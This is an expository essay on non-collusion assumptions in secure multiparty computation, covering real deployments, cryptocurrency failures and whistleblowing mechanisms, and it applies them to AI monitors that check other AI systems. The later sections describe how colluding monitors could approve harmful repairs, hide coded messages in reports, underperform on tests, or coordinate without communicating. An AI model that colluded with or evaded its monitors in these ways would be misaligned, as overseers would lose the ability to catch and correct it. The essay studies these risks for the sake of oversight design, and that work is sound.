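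Alon, Omri and Paskin-Cherniavsky (2020), in *MPC with Friends and Foes*, avoid this assumption by requiring more of the protocol. They start from an attack on shared secrets. Suppose five people hold Shamir shares of everyone's inputs, with a threshold of two. Ana and Ben, who are malicious, send all their shares to Carla. She now has three shares of each input, including her own, and can reconstruct them all. Under the usual definition this isn't a breach, because Carla is honest. Telling her to delete unexpected messages won't reliably help, since Ana and Ben may be able to hide the shares inside messages she is supposed to receive.

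Alon and colleagues require that the view of any $h$ honest parties can also be simulated, even if the $t$ malicious ones send them everything they know. For parties with limited computing power, they prove that every function has such a protocol, with guaranteed results, if and only if

$$2t + h < n.$$

Protecting against two malicious parties and one curious honest party therefore takes at least six participants, compared with five under the ordinary definition. But nobody has to assume that Ana and Ben will keep their shares from Carla.

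### An AI system that reviews another's report

Suppose an AI system repairs a company's software and writes a report on its changes. A second AI system reads the report and either approves the changes or flags them. The company trusts neither system but hopes that they won't work together. It can run them in separate sessions without shared memory, which makes them independent in one sense. That would be enough if both were semi-honest, but the first system can put anything in the report, including a message to the second system.

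The definition of non-cooperation can't help here, because any useful report violates it, even an entirely honest one. The reviewer's output is its verdict, so a report meets the definition only if somebody could fake it from the word "approve" and what the reviewer already knew. Such a report would tell the reviewer nothing new about the repair. Alon and colleagues' remedy doesn't carry over either, because it protects inputs that the recipient doesn't need to see, whereas the reviewer has to read the report.

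One repair is to list what the reviewer is entitled to learn, such as which files changed and which tests passed, and require that somebody who knew only those facts could have written the report. This might work for a standard form, and it resembles the protocols that remove hidden channels from messages. It is much harder for a free-form explanation, because nobody can list in advance everything it may properly contain. A statistical standard for normal reports has a similar problem. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) points out that collecting examples of innocent model reasoning requires already knowing which examples hide something.

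The company could instead limit how much hidden information a report can carry, for instance by keeping reports short. But *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that limiting information doesn't limit harm when the sender can choose what to send. If two systems share an understanding of what matters, a single bit can select the most damaging outcome. The reviewer's decision is a single bit, so a colluding author only has to convey which changes to let through.

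Anwar and colleagues propose a condition that allows informative messages. They compare the intended reader with an outsider of similar ability who doesn't know any private code. For the software company, the condition would be that the report helps the reviewer no more than it helps the outsider:

$$\Delta = I_{\text{reviewer}} - I_{\text{outsider}} \leq 0.$$

Here $I$ is how much access to the report improves a reader's score on a test task. Both readers should benefit about equally from a repair that the author explains openly, but only the reviewer should benefit from a message that the author hides in the wording.

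Anwar and colleagues tried this on models that had to track whether a coin showed heads or tails. They trained one model to use code words in its written reasoning, such as "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. The reasoning raised that model's own accuracy by 52 percentage points, but a model that hadn't learned any code words got 92 percent less benefit from it. When the same model wrote and read the reasoning, the gap in benefit was about zero.

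A company could measure this gap, but a gap of zero wouldn't prove that the report has no hidden content. The test task may not depend on that content. When Anwar and colleagues scrambled the words of a solution but left its numbers intact, the outsider could still use it to answer a maths problem, but had trouble telling whether the text mentioned being evaluated. The reviewer might also underperform on purpose, or act on the message only after the test. A positive gap wouldn't prove that there is hidden content either, since the outsider may just be less capable.

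*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests how a message affects its recipient's behaviour. In a simulated market, two AI sellers shared a secret code in which a message beginning with S meant "keep your price" and one beginning with L meant "lower it". Denamganaï reworded the messages without changing their meaning and replayed them to the partner and to an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model without the secret instructions. Rewording changed the partner's behaviour by 0.59 more than the outsider's, on a scale where 1 is a complete change. Without a code, the difference was close to zero. An AI monitor that read only the sender's messages reported no collusion in any of the 50 markets, including the 20 with a code.

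This test could expose a reviewer that responds to a code in the report's wording. It can't detect a code carried by meaning, for example by which of two true details the author mentions, because rewording preserves the meaning. It also works less well if the code was learned in training, since a fresh copy of the model will respond to it too. That is a serious limitation if the author and the reviewer are the same model. An outsider built on a different model might not share the code, but it might also react differently for reasons unrelated to collusion. Denamganaï's sellers also had no information about the test, whereas real colluders might prepare for it.

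These conditions all concern information, which is appropriate when the harm is that somebody learns a secret. But the company mainly fears a false approval, and the reviewer could read an honest description of a serious flaw and still approve the repair. Foxabbott and colleagues offer a definition closer to this concern, under which agents collude if they act to benefit jointly at a victim's expense. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) objects that this definition requires exact knowledge of what each agent wants. The company wanted a reviewer because it lacks that knowledge.

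## Reasons given for expecting no collusion, and how they held up

Anyone who splits data between two servers needs a reason to believe the operators will not recombine it. Kamara and colleagues list several in their paper's introduction. Collusion may be infeasible or too costly, or physical barriers, the law or conflicting interests may prevent it. Separate attackers may also have compromised the parties, with neither attacker able to get into the system the other controls. For example, malware spreading through a network may have infected one party while an intruder targeted the other's machine.

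These reasons address different threats. A contract may deter two companies from sharing data, but it won't stop a thief who breaks into both. Separate computer systems make the theft harder, but the companies can still exchange data whenever they like. Only a physical barrier to communication would stop parties that have decided to collude, and two companies rarely have one between them. The case for expecting no collusion therefore usually needs one argument about what the operators want and another about who could break in.

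### How briefly papers argue for the assumption

Recent papers often give only one of these arguments, in a sentence or two. In *Silent Guardians*, Li and Zhang (2026) describe a protocol that lets a hospital place a diagnostic model on two cloud servers, so that patients can use it without either server learning the model or the patients' data. They write that the servers could belong to independent providers such as AWS and Azure, "making collusion unlikely in practice". The protocol detects a false result if one server is malicious, but they leave protection against two colluding servers to future work.

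*P2RAG* (Ming, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that finds documents relevant to a user's prompt while two servers hold shares of both the documents and the prompt. It calls the assumption that the servers don't collude "common and widely used", cites two earlier papers that make it, and repeats the 2011 list from Kamara and colleagues, which it introduces as a statement by Microsoft. That list gives ways in which non-collusion can come about, but no evidence that any of them applies to a particular pair of servers.

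Ming and colleagues also mention Signal's service for recovering account data, which uses protected hardware from different manufacturers, and Coinbase's wallet service, which divides control between its own server and the user's device. An attacker therefore needs more than a single flawed chip or stolen phone. Both are good examples of the argument from separate attackers, but they give little reason to think that two cloud companies would turn down a profitable offer to collude.

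*MORSE* also cites earlier schemes, but it adds a reason why two cloud providers would not collude. If one gives its shares to the other, the recipient has proof of a data leak. The recipient could use privacy law to have its competitor punished and then take over the competitor's customers. Since each provider knows this, neither will leak its shares.

This deterrent works if one provider leaks and the other has done nothing wrong. If they swap shares, both have broken the law, and neither can report the other without incriminating itself. The evidence that was supposed to deter them could then discourage each from betraying the other. The argument also leaves out the data's value, which might be high enough for a provider to accept some risk of a fine.

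In *Crypte* (Roy Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues, 2020), one server computes statistics on encrypted records and another holds the decryption key. The paper suggests Google and Symantec as possible operators. Both could sign affidavits, and a breach would bring legal consequences and public embarrassment. The company with the key also has no use for the statistics, so it has little incentive to collude. The paper adds two physical safeguards: the key could sit inside secure hardware, or a trusted mediator could watch the messages between the servers.

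An affidavit deters a company from colluding only if the company expects to be caught. Pooling shares leaves no trace in the protocol, so discovery depends on an employee talking or the data turning up somewhere it shouldn't. A company with no use for the statistics might still collude, because it could sell access to them.

### The Danish sugar beet auction

Deployed systems show more clearly what the assumption involves, because somebody had to decide who would run each server. In *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues report what they believe was the first large-scale practical use of MPC. On 14 January 2008, the computation set the price at which Danish farmers traded contracts to grow sugar beet. Each of the 1,229 bidders had stated how much they would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices, and the computation found the price at which supply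 met demand. About 25,000 tons of production rights changed owner.

The farmers sold their beets to Danisco, the only processor in the country. They didn't want Danisco to run the auction, because bids reveal how productive and solvent a farm is, and Danisco could have used this when renegotiating their contracts. But Danisco administered those contracts and held some of them as security for farmers' debts, so an auction without it was not acceptable either. A consulting firm could have acted as a trusted auctioneer, but that would have been very expensive.

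Three parties therefore ran the computation together: Danisco, the growers' association DKS, and SIMAP, the research project to which Bogetoft and colleagues belonged. They used Shamir's shares with a threshold of one, so no party could read a bid alone, but any two could have read them all. The protocol assumed semi-honest parties. According to Bogetoft and colleagues, none of the three seriously suspected the others of an active attack, and none wanted to be responsible for storing the bids, so MPC allowed each of them to "choose not to know".

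Danisco and DKS had conflicting interests, which is a strong reason to expect that they would not collude. But any two of the three parties could have opened the bids, and the researchers had no commercial conflict with either Danisco or DKS. Farmers had to trust the researchers not to collude with either one, based on the researchers' integrity and desire to see the technology succeed.

The separation was also less complete in practice than in theory. The research team had built the system, and the three parties ran it on three laptops connected to one local network. However, each party kept its own secret key on a password-protected USB stick, which its representative had to plug in to start the computation.

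The auction went well enough that the organisers held a second one. This is good evidence that the protocol works, but hardly any evidence about whether the parties colluded, because the auction would have produced the same price if two of them had secretly pooled their shares.

### Private measurement with Prio and Divvi Up

Prio, which Dan Boneh and Henry Corrigan-Gibbs invented at Stanford in 2017, collects statistics from many devices without revealing what any one device reported. It uses random shares as in the salary example, but the devices send the shares to separate servers, which add them.

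During the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities used Prio to learn how well Apple and Google's contact-tracing system was working. Apple, Google, the National Cancer Institute, the MITRE Corporation and the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a nonprofit, ran the servers (Geoghegan, 2022, *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics*). Two of the servers added up the shares, and the partners placed one on Amazon's cloud and the other on Google's so that nobody could reassemble the data.

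Geoghegan says the non-collusion assumption means that no single organisation controls both servers. This is easier to check than Kamara and colleagues' definition, but weaker, because two separate organisations can satisfy it and still exchange their shares.

Keeping the servers apart took a lot of work. A program on Amazon's cloud had to exchange credentials four times before it could read a file on Google's, and Geoghegan warns that each component involved could introduce a security hole. The phones also relied on an authority controlled by Apple to certify the two servers' encryption keys. In principle, anyone who controlled that authority and could intercept the uploads could have certified two keys of their own and read both shares. In the standard that ISRG and others later developed, devices get each server's key directly from that server.

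ISRG now offers this kind of measurement as a service called Divvi Up. Its best-known user is Mozilla, which wants to know how the Firefox browser performs on particular websites without learning who visits them. One share of each measurement goes to ISRG and the other to a server that Mozilla runs (Pitman, 2023, *Divvi Up is providing privacy-preserving metrics for Firefox*). Because Mozilla both wants the statistics and holds one of the shares, users' privacy from Mozilla depends on ISRG withholding the other.

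Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023) argues that ISRG would have a strong incentive to refuse if Mozilla tried to persuade it to cheat, because ISRG has staked its reputation on running the service faithfully. This is a more specific argument than "different cloud providers". ISRG also runs Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that many websites use to prove their identity, and it could hardly continue to do so if people stopped trusting it. As with affidavits, though, ISRG's reputation is at risk only if someone discovers the cheating.

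*Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* (Jones and Geoghegan, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the system had been in production for more than three years and had processed over 4.5 billion reports, sometimes more than 450 million in a week. It describes three obstacles that had kept MPC out of practical use: slow computation, the need for expert cryptographers, and the difficulty of finding an independent organisation willing to run the second server. The last was the hardest, though researchers tend to settle it in a single sentence in their papers.

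### Three failures outside the protocol

These deployments provide little evidence about whether collusion occurred. Cryptocurrency systems are more informative because failures cost money and people eventually notice. Many also divide control among several key holders, a minimum number of whom must approve a transfer.

**Multichain** ran a bridge between blockchains, which locked up a customer's assets on one blockchain and issued tokens of equal value on another. Fantom, a customer, said in court that Multichain's user agreement promised that a group of MPC nodes controlled the bridge and were "incapable of one-person control". On 7 July 2023, more than $127 million left the bridge's wallet.

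Multichain then published a statement, quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun's Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023). The company said that all the node servers had been running under the chief executive's personal cloud account, that Chinese police had taken him from his home in May, and that no one else on the team could log in. In *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024), the Singapore High Court awarded Fantom about $2.2 million. Multichain did not take part in the case, so the judgment mainly records the facts as Fantom asserted them, and the judge made no finding on where the assets had gone.

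The nodes counted as separate parties in the protocol, but one person controlled the account they all ran on. In terms of Hirt and Maurer's lists, the set of parties that could be corrupt together included every party, and no protocol can withstand that. Customers could not have learned this by studying the cryptography. The same problem could arise with servers at AWS and Azure if one customer rents both, because that customer can log in to each.

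Sky Mavis, which makes the online game Axie Infinity, also created the Ronin blockchain. Any five of the nine validators on Ronin's bridge could approve a withdrawal. On 23 March 2022, an attacker used five validators' keys to take 173,600 ether and 25.5 million digital dollars. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) reports that Sky Mavis held four of the nine keys, so a single break-in at the company yielded all four.

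The fifth validator belonged to the Axie DAO, which Fortune (2022) describes as a decentralised organisation associated with the game. In November 2021, Sky Mavis asked the Axie DAO for help with heavy traffic, and the DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, so the attacker got the last signature from inside Sky Mavis's systems. The company noticed the theft six days later, when a user could not make a withdrawal.

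A rule of five out of nine withstands any four corrupt validators. Sky Mavis alone ran four, so an attacker who compromised it needed only one more signature, and the forgotten permission let the attacker obtain that signature from the second organisation's validator through Sky Mavis. Ronin blamed the small number of validators, but adding more would have helped only if other organisations had held the additional keys.

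Ronin also raised the number of required signatures from five to eight. That makes theft harder, but all withdrawals now stop if any two validators are offline. Sky Mavis had chosen five because some validators kept falling behind the rest of the network.

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit required several employees to approve each transfer out of an offline wallet. They managed the wallet through a web interface made by another company, Safe{Wallet}. Communications of the ACM reports that attackers got into a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and changed the interface's code. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the altered code targeted only Bybit's wallets.

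On 21 February 2025, the employees approved what looked like a routine transfer but was actually a request that gave the attackers control of the wallet. The security company NCC Group points out that the attackers did not target the multi-signature scheme directly. They did not need to, because the employees who held the keys signed the request.

Each signer made a reasonable decision based on false information from a single source, so this could happen without any of them being corrupt. A threshold offers no protection when every honest party receives the same false input, and ten more signers using the same interface would probably have approved the transfer too. A signer who checked the request with different software might have stopped it.

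### Applying the reasons to AI monitors

Suppose again that a company uses several AI monitors to check the work of another AI system. The company can physically separate its monitors more thoroughly than users of two cloud providers can separate the providers. It can run each monitor without a network connection, erase its memory after every task and record everything it receives and sends, which no one could do with the staff of two companies. But isolation only stops the monitors from exchanging messages, and copies of one model may be able to collude without any.

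The argument that collusion is too difficult and risky is much weaker for AI monitors than for companies. Two companies that want to collude have to approach each other, agree on how to divide the gains, and keep their employees quiet, and every additional participant makes exposure more likely. Copies of a model with a hidden aim have nothing to negotiate, and a tenth copy is no more likely to expose the plan than the first.

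Unless somebody builds penalties that affect the model itself, law and contract can deter only the people around it, since a model has no property to lose and nobody can sue it. A developer could sign an affidavit like the one Roy Chowdhury and colleagues propose, promising not to make its monitors collude with other systems. This might prevent a deliberate arrangement between two companies. But a developer can keep such a promise in good faith and still sell a model that colludes, because the developer may not know what aims the model acquired in training.

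Business interests and reputation also belong to the developer rather than the model. *MORSE* expects each cloud provider to expose the other in order to win over the other's customers, but a model has no customers. If the same developer makes both the monitors and the system they check, it may even prefer not to find serious problems, whereas a competing laboratory has a commercial reason to look for them.

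However, that reason influences only the laboratory's staff. In the sugar beet auction, Danisco's server ran its software as written, so Danisco's interests were a fair guide to how its server would behave. A laboratory can't be as sure how its model will behave. The laboratory may sincerely want to expose a competitor's flaws but give the job to a model that keeps quiet about them.

The argument from separate attackers holds only if whatever corrupts one monitor cannot easily reach the others. Models from one developer fail this condition because they usually share training data, staff and computers, and often they are the same weights with different instructions. Someone who tampers with the training data could affect all of them. Models from different developers are harder to corrupt together, although their training data may overlap.

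### Laboratories that test each other's models

Three of these reasons, conflicting interests, reputation and legal liability, are stronger when one laboratory checks another's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models, and both published their results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its models' safeguards so that the other could complete the tests.

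Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with harmful requests. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. The two competitors published these criticisms of each other's products, which is some evidence for the argument that conflicting interests discourage collusion.

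The arrangement was still much weaker than the separation between Mozilla and ISRG. It was a single exercise rather than continuous supervision, and it covered models that were already public. Each company depended on the other for access. Each was also about to publish a report on the other, which gave both some reason to be polite, much as two cloud providers that have swapped shares have a reason to keep quiet. Anthropic did part of its testing with a Claude model as an automated auditor, so its results depended partly on whether that model looked for problems and reported them honestly.

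The three cryptocurrency failures suggest more things to check before counting AI monitors as separate. Multichain's customers needed to know who could log in to the nodes. For AI monitors, the equivalent is knowing who can change their instructions, which may include an AI system that helps administer the company's computers. Ronin's users needed to know how many keys an attacker could get from a single break-in, including through old permissions. Bybit's signers needed a second way to see what they were signing.

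| Arrangement | Can one account change every monitor? | Can one flawed model decide the vote? | Do all monitors rely on one record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five copies of one model, run by one company | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Models from five developers, run by one company | Yes | No, if their flaws are unrelated | Usually |
| Five laboratories, each running its own model | No | No, if their flaws are unrelated | Yes, unless each collects its own evidence |

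The last column is the easiest to overlook, because buying monitors from more developers does not change it. Suppose an AI system repairs software and writes a report on its changes. Monitors from five different developers would be in the same position as Bybit's signers if they read only the report. At least one monitor would have to examine the changed code and run its own tests on a computer that the system being checked cannot alter.

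## Making collusion costly with penalties and whistleblowing

Lawsuits and lost reputations deter only colluders who expect to be caught, so some cryptographers try to build both the penalty and the detection into their schemes. Typically, every participant pays a deposit in advance, and a colluder who exposes the others receives part of what they forfeit. Such schemes assume that the parties each seek their own profit and would betray the others for enough money, rather than acting as a single adversary.

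### Two cloud companies in a prisoner's dilemma

*Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) considers a client who pays two cloud companies to run the same computation and then compares their answers. This is cheaper than the earlier methods, since comparing answers usually took at least three clouds, and a cryptographic proof that a single cloud had computed correctly cost at least a thousand times as much as the computation. But with only two clouds, the client will accept a wrong answer if both skip the work and send the same invented number.

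To prevent this, all three sign a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. In this "Prisoner's contract", each cloud pays a deposit $d$. If the answers match, each cloud gets its deposit back plus a fee $w$. If they differ, a trusted arbiter repeats the computation at a cost of $a$. A cloud that sent a wrong answer loses its deposit, and a cloud that sent the right one also receives what remains of that deposit after the arbiter's cost. A cloud spends $c$ to compute honestly and nothing to invent an answer.

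Suppose the fee is 100, the computation costs 60, the arbiter costs 250 and the deposit is 400.

| What the clouds do | Profit of an honest cloud | Profit of a cheating cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Both compute the answer | w − c = 40 | |
| One computes, the other cheats | w − c + d − a = 190 | −d = −400 |
| Both send the same wrong answer | | w = 100 |

Both clouds would earn more by cheating together (100 each) than by computing honestly (40 each). But each cloud does better by computing honestly, whatever it expects the other to do. If the other cheats, it earns 190 instead of 100, and if the other is honest, it earns 40 instead of losing 400. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever $d > c + a$, which here means a deposit above 310.

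The clouds can escape the dilemma with their own smart contract, which Dong and colleagues call the "Colluder's contract". A ringleader pays the other cloud a bribe, and each puts up a second deposit that it loses if it alone breaks the agreement. If the bribe is 20 and the deposit is 600, cheating together earns the ringleader 80 and the follower 120. A follower that secretly computes the right answer still earns 190 from the client but loses the 600. With these numbers, any second deposit above 570 makes collusion the rational outcome.

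The client responds with a "Traitor's contract", which protects the first cloud to report the plot. The traitor sends the agreed wrong answer under the Prisoner's contract, so it keeps its deposit with the ringleader, and separately gives the client the right answer. The client then calls the arbiter, who finds both official answers wrong, and each cloud loses its deposit of 400. But the client pays the traitor 650, which is the fee plus what remains of the two lost deposits after the arbiter's cost. Counting the bribe and the cost of computing, the traitor ends up with 210 instead of 120, while the ringleader loses 420. Since any follower would do this, neither cloud wants to be the ringleader.

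The clouds could make a further contract to destroy both of their second deposits whenever the client calls the arbiter. Reporting would then cost the traitor 600, far more than it gains. Dong and colleagues think a further contract between the clouds would be pointless, because once the arbiter steps in, a cloud's payoff depends only on whether it cheated. That is true of what the client pays, but not of losses the clouds agree to impose on each other.

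### Proving that somebody pooled their shares

The arbiter can settle a dispute because a false answer differs from the right one. Servers that recover a secret too early produce no wrong answer, so their collusion must be proved another way.

Goyal, Song and Srinivasan (2021), in *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, imagine a collector who advertises $100 for each server's share of a client's data. To reassure the sellers, the collector asks them to process each share first in a way meant to remove anything that could identify its source. A separate program recovers the data from enough processed shares. With traceable secret sharing, the client can identify at least one seller with some probability and give a court evidence against it. The scheme creates the shares through a secure two-party computation, because a client who knew a server's entire share could fake the evidence.

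No seller has to confess, but the client must obtain the processed shares, the instructions for processing them and the collector's program. The client could get these if the police seize them or if the collector was working for the client all along. The method doesn't help if enough servers pool their shares among themselves, because then there is no collector to expose.

Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Sharing with Snitching*, deal with this case by ensuring that at least one colluder ends up with proof of the collusion. That colluder can submit it to a judge, such as a smart contract, which then confiscates another colluder's deposit. The client can't get this proof just by signing each share, because Ben could remove the signature before passing his share to Dan. Ben and Dan could even use MPC to recover the secret without either seeing the other's share.

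The scheme blocks this by requiring an enormous number of hashes, scrambling operations that are fast on a single computer but would take far too long inside an MPC protocol. One of the colluders therefore has to compute them on its own machine, which gives it what it needs for a proof. An honest participant is safe even if the client and all the other participants try to frame it. But the scheme does not protect against a single adversary who holds enough shares, because that adversary has no partner who could report it.

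The third approach makes no assumption about how the colluders pool their shares. In the scheme of Gong, Kate and colleagues (2025), in *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, the proof is knowledge of the secret itself, which nobody should have before the agreed date. The first participant to prove such knowledge receives a reward $r$, and all the others pay a penalty $p$. Colluders therefore have to race each other to report. At least one of them can't expect to win more than half the time, and that one will refuse to collude if

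$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p + s - r) > V,$$

where $s$ is the fee for holding a share honestly and $V$ is the most the secret could be worth. For a secret worth 1,000, a fee of 100 and a reward of 500, the penalty has to be more than 2,400.

The race works only if every group that could recover the secret includes at least two self-interested participants. If a group has only one, and its other members are malicious enough to ignore their own losses, the self-interested participant can collude and be sure of winning the race. The penalty then also falls on people who took no part in the collusion.

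A second mechanism avoids punishing innocent participants by restricting which groups can recover the secret. For example, seven participants can form seven groups of three such that any two participants share exactly one group. If two members of a group report, their reports identify the third colluder. However, only seven of the 35 possible trios can recover the secret, and it can become unrecoverable if three particular participants are absent, whereas an ordinary three-out-of-seven scheme fails only if five are absent. In this example, deterrence also requires that no participant be malicious.

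Repetition can also weaken the race. If the same participants hold one secret after another with no known end, patient colluders may give up a reward today to keep profiting from collusion later. Gong and colleagues therefore add a condition that depends on how much the most patient participant values future income.

### Smart collusion

All these reward schemes rest on the assumption that colluders can't penalise a traitor heavily enough to deter betrayal. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and considers smart collusion, in which the colluders know the rules meant to stop them and bind each other with enforceable penalties for defecting. The paper presents the idea as new, although the Colluder's contract of 2017 is an early special case. It also mentions a stronger version of secret sharing with snitching (Bormet and colleagues, 2025), in which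 colluders may use a smart contract, but only for one particular kind of retaliation.

A whistleblowing protocol, under one definition, combines a proof of collusion with payments that give someone a reason to submit it. If too many parties collude, at least one of them must be able to produce the proof, and otherwise it must be impossible for anyone to produce it. For example, a group of servers might sign documents and be required to record every request in a public log. If the servers secretly sign a document for a client, the client can prove collusion by showing a valid signature on a document that is missing from the log.

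Privacy can make such a proof impossible. If the log reveals nothing about which documents the servers signed, nobody can show that one is missing. Kelkar and colleagues prove this in general. For some services, they suggest a compromise in which the log stores a scrambled version of each request that others can check but can't reverse.

Suppose five parties each deposit 1,000 and would each gain 50 if all five colluded. If exactly one of them blows the whistle, that party receives all five deposits. If two or more do, everyone loses their deposit and nobody gets a reward, since otherwise the colluders could all report and share the money out again. Whistleblowing is anonymous. The table shows each party's total profit, including the 50 from colluding.

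| What happens after all five collude | Whistleblower | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reports | 50 | 50 |
| One reports and faces no retaliation | 4,050 | −950 |
| One reports, and a side contract destroys 4,000 from each colluder | 50 | −4,950 |
| One reports by agreement and pays the others 3,800 in total | 250 | 0 |

Without retaliation, the colluders won't all stay silent, because any of them with a proof can make 4,000 more by reporting. The others expect a loss of 950, so at least one of them refuses to collude in the first place.

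The colluders can respond by each paying 4,000 in advance into a contract that destroys all of this money if anyone reports. They don't need to know who reported, since everyone is punished alike. A whistleblower now gains 4,000 from the original deposits but loses 4,000 in the contract, so reporting is no longer profitable.

The colluders can also do this slightly more cheaply by letting one of them report and share the reward. The reporter pays 950 to each of the other four, which, added to the 50 each made from colluding, exactly covers their lost deposits. This takes a retaliation deposit of only 3,800 to guarantee that the reporter won't keep the money.

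For $n$ colluders who each deposit $D$ and gain $V$, the mechanism holds against retaliation deposits up to almost

$$(n-1)(D-V).$$

In the example, the limit is 4 × 950 = 3,800. It rises to about 4,000 if each colluder's gain is negligible and falls to 2,400 if each gains 400. If each gains 1,000 or more, the mechanism offers no protection, because the colluders can afford to lose their deposits.

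No mechanism can do much better. A retaliation deposit of $(n-1)D$, here 4,000, defeats every mechanism that pays its rewards out of the deposits of $D$, because a whistleblower can never win more than the other four have paid in. Kelkar and colleagues show that a lower retaliation deposit of $(n-1)(D-V)$ is enough to defeat any mechanism with the same deposit $D$ when only one colluder has a proof. They prove the same for several proof holders under further conditions on the mechanism.

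Unconditional protection is therefore impossible. Anonymous reporting doesn't help, because the colluders can threaten everybody at once. A proof that identifies every colluder doesn't help either, because in the example the mechanism already takes a deposit from all five. Outside money could raise the reward, but the colluders could then raise their own deposits to match.

The result still leaves the honest side with a large advantage. Each colluder has to put up almost $n-1$ times as much as the mechanism requires from each participant. Kelkar and colleagues calculate that with a thousand participants, requiring an extra $1,000 from each forces colluders to risk about a million dollars each. A participant who can't raise that much can't join the collusion. But the designer has to know roughly how much collusion is worth, which is easy for a shared wallet with a known balance but perhaps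 impossible for a service that signs any document.

How long each party can leave its deposit in place can also matter. Servers that run a permanent business can leave theirs for as long as they operate, but a client who wants one secret favour will want its retaliation deposit back soon. Once it has the money, it can report the servers without risk. To prevent this, the servers would have to keep the deposit forever, which would probably cost the client more than the favour is worth. Kelkar and colleagues can therefore guarantee protection in this case, however large the retaliation deposit.

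### What would count as proof against an AI monitor

Suppose a company has several AI monitors review the repairs that another AI system makes to the company's software, and rewards a monitor for reporting that the others approved a harmful repair. Sometimes the monitor can prove its report. If it supplies an input that makes the repaired program leak customer data, an engineer can run the program on that input to check. The engineer plays the part of Dong and colleagues' arbiter. A company that can't afford to have an engineer examine every repair may well be able to afford it for a few disputed ones.

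When nobody can run such a test, as with a research plan, rewarding a monitor for accusations creates an incentive to invent them. Gong and colleagues fine participants for false reports, but this works only if somebody can tell which reports are false.

Even proof that a repair is harmful doesn't prove collusion. The Prisoner's contract treats deliberate cheating and honest mistakes alike, which is reasonable when a computation has one right answer that any competent cloud can find. But two copies of a model may overlook the same flaw without planning to, and penalising them for it would discourage mistakes in general rather than collusion.

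### What a model could forfeit

Deposits from the monitors' developers, like contracts, would deter the developers but not the models. The company could instead threaten to stop using a monitor it catches colluding. That threat would deter the model only if its aims depend on staying in use.

The most natural candidate is the reward that a model receives in training. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) explains its advantage over money, at least in economic theory. The paper treats rewards for AI agents as free, because a higher score need not cost anybody anything, and as unlimited in size. It also assumes that an agent adds the reward to whatever else it wants, so a large enough reward can outweigh any other preference.

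One of their mechanisms scores each agent's report against the other agents' reports. In their smallest example, restated here for two monitors, half of all repairs are safe, and both monitors see a clean test result for these. When a repair is harmful, one monitor, chosen at random, sees a warning and the other sees a clean result. The company wants to approve a repair only if both results are clean, but each monitor would like to approve everything. One part of the reward cancels out this preference. The rest depends on the two reports, with the scores here multiplied by nine to avoid fractions.

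| | The other reports "clean" | The other reports "warning" |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor reports "clean" | 7 | 1 |
| A monitor reports "warning" | 9 | −9 |

A monitor that sees a warning knows that the other saw a clean result. If the other is honest, reporting the warning earns 9 points and hiding it earns 7. A monitor that sees a clean result believes there is a two-thirds chance that the other did too, so it expects 5 points for reporting the truth and 3 for a false warning. Each monitor therefore does best by being honest as long as the other is honest. Bergemann and colleagues prove that similar scores can enforce any behaviour the agents are capable of, provided that agents with different information or aims also hold different beliefs about each other.

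But the proof considers only what one agent could gain if it alone changed its behaviour. In this example, honest monitors average 6 points per repair. If both always reported "clean", they would each earn 7, and every harmful repair would get through. The only deterrent is that either could earn 9 by reporting a warning while the other keeps reporting "clean". The monitors are therefore in the same position as the two clouds under the Prisoner's contract, and an enforceable agreement would let them collude.

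Bergemann and colleagues also describe a mechanism that ties both agents' rewards to the difference between their actions. That difference is used to calculate each agent's bias and correct for it. This requires the biases to be in opposite directions and related by a known formula. Two copies of one model are probably biased in the same direction, so their actions would reveal little about how biased they are.

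### Whether training reward works like a deposit

A deposit deters collusion because its owner knows it could be lost. Training reward can influence a model in the same way, but it also makes the behaviour that earned it more likely. A training penalty for collusion could therefore make a model less inclined to collude even if the model never considers the penalty.

Training can penalise only collusion that somebody detects. If two monitors approve a harmful repair and nobody notices, their good scores reinforce the collusion. Scoring also usually stops once the models are in use, when collusion would do the most harm. The developer can still threaten to retrain a model that colludes, but this deters collusion only if the model's choices depend on how retraining would change it.

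A developer also can't count on rewards of unlimited size. Many training methods rescale rewards, so a penalty a thousand times larger doesn't have a thousand times the effect. This limits the seemingly unbeatable advantage that an overseer would get from penalties that cost nothing to impose under the theory of Kelkar and colleagues, in which a larger deposit always forces colluders to risk more. It is also uncertain whether a trained model seeks reward at all. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences that emerge from training are often opaque. A model may have learned to pursue something that was only correlated with high scores.

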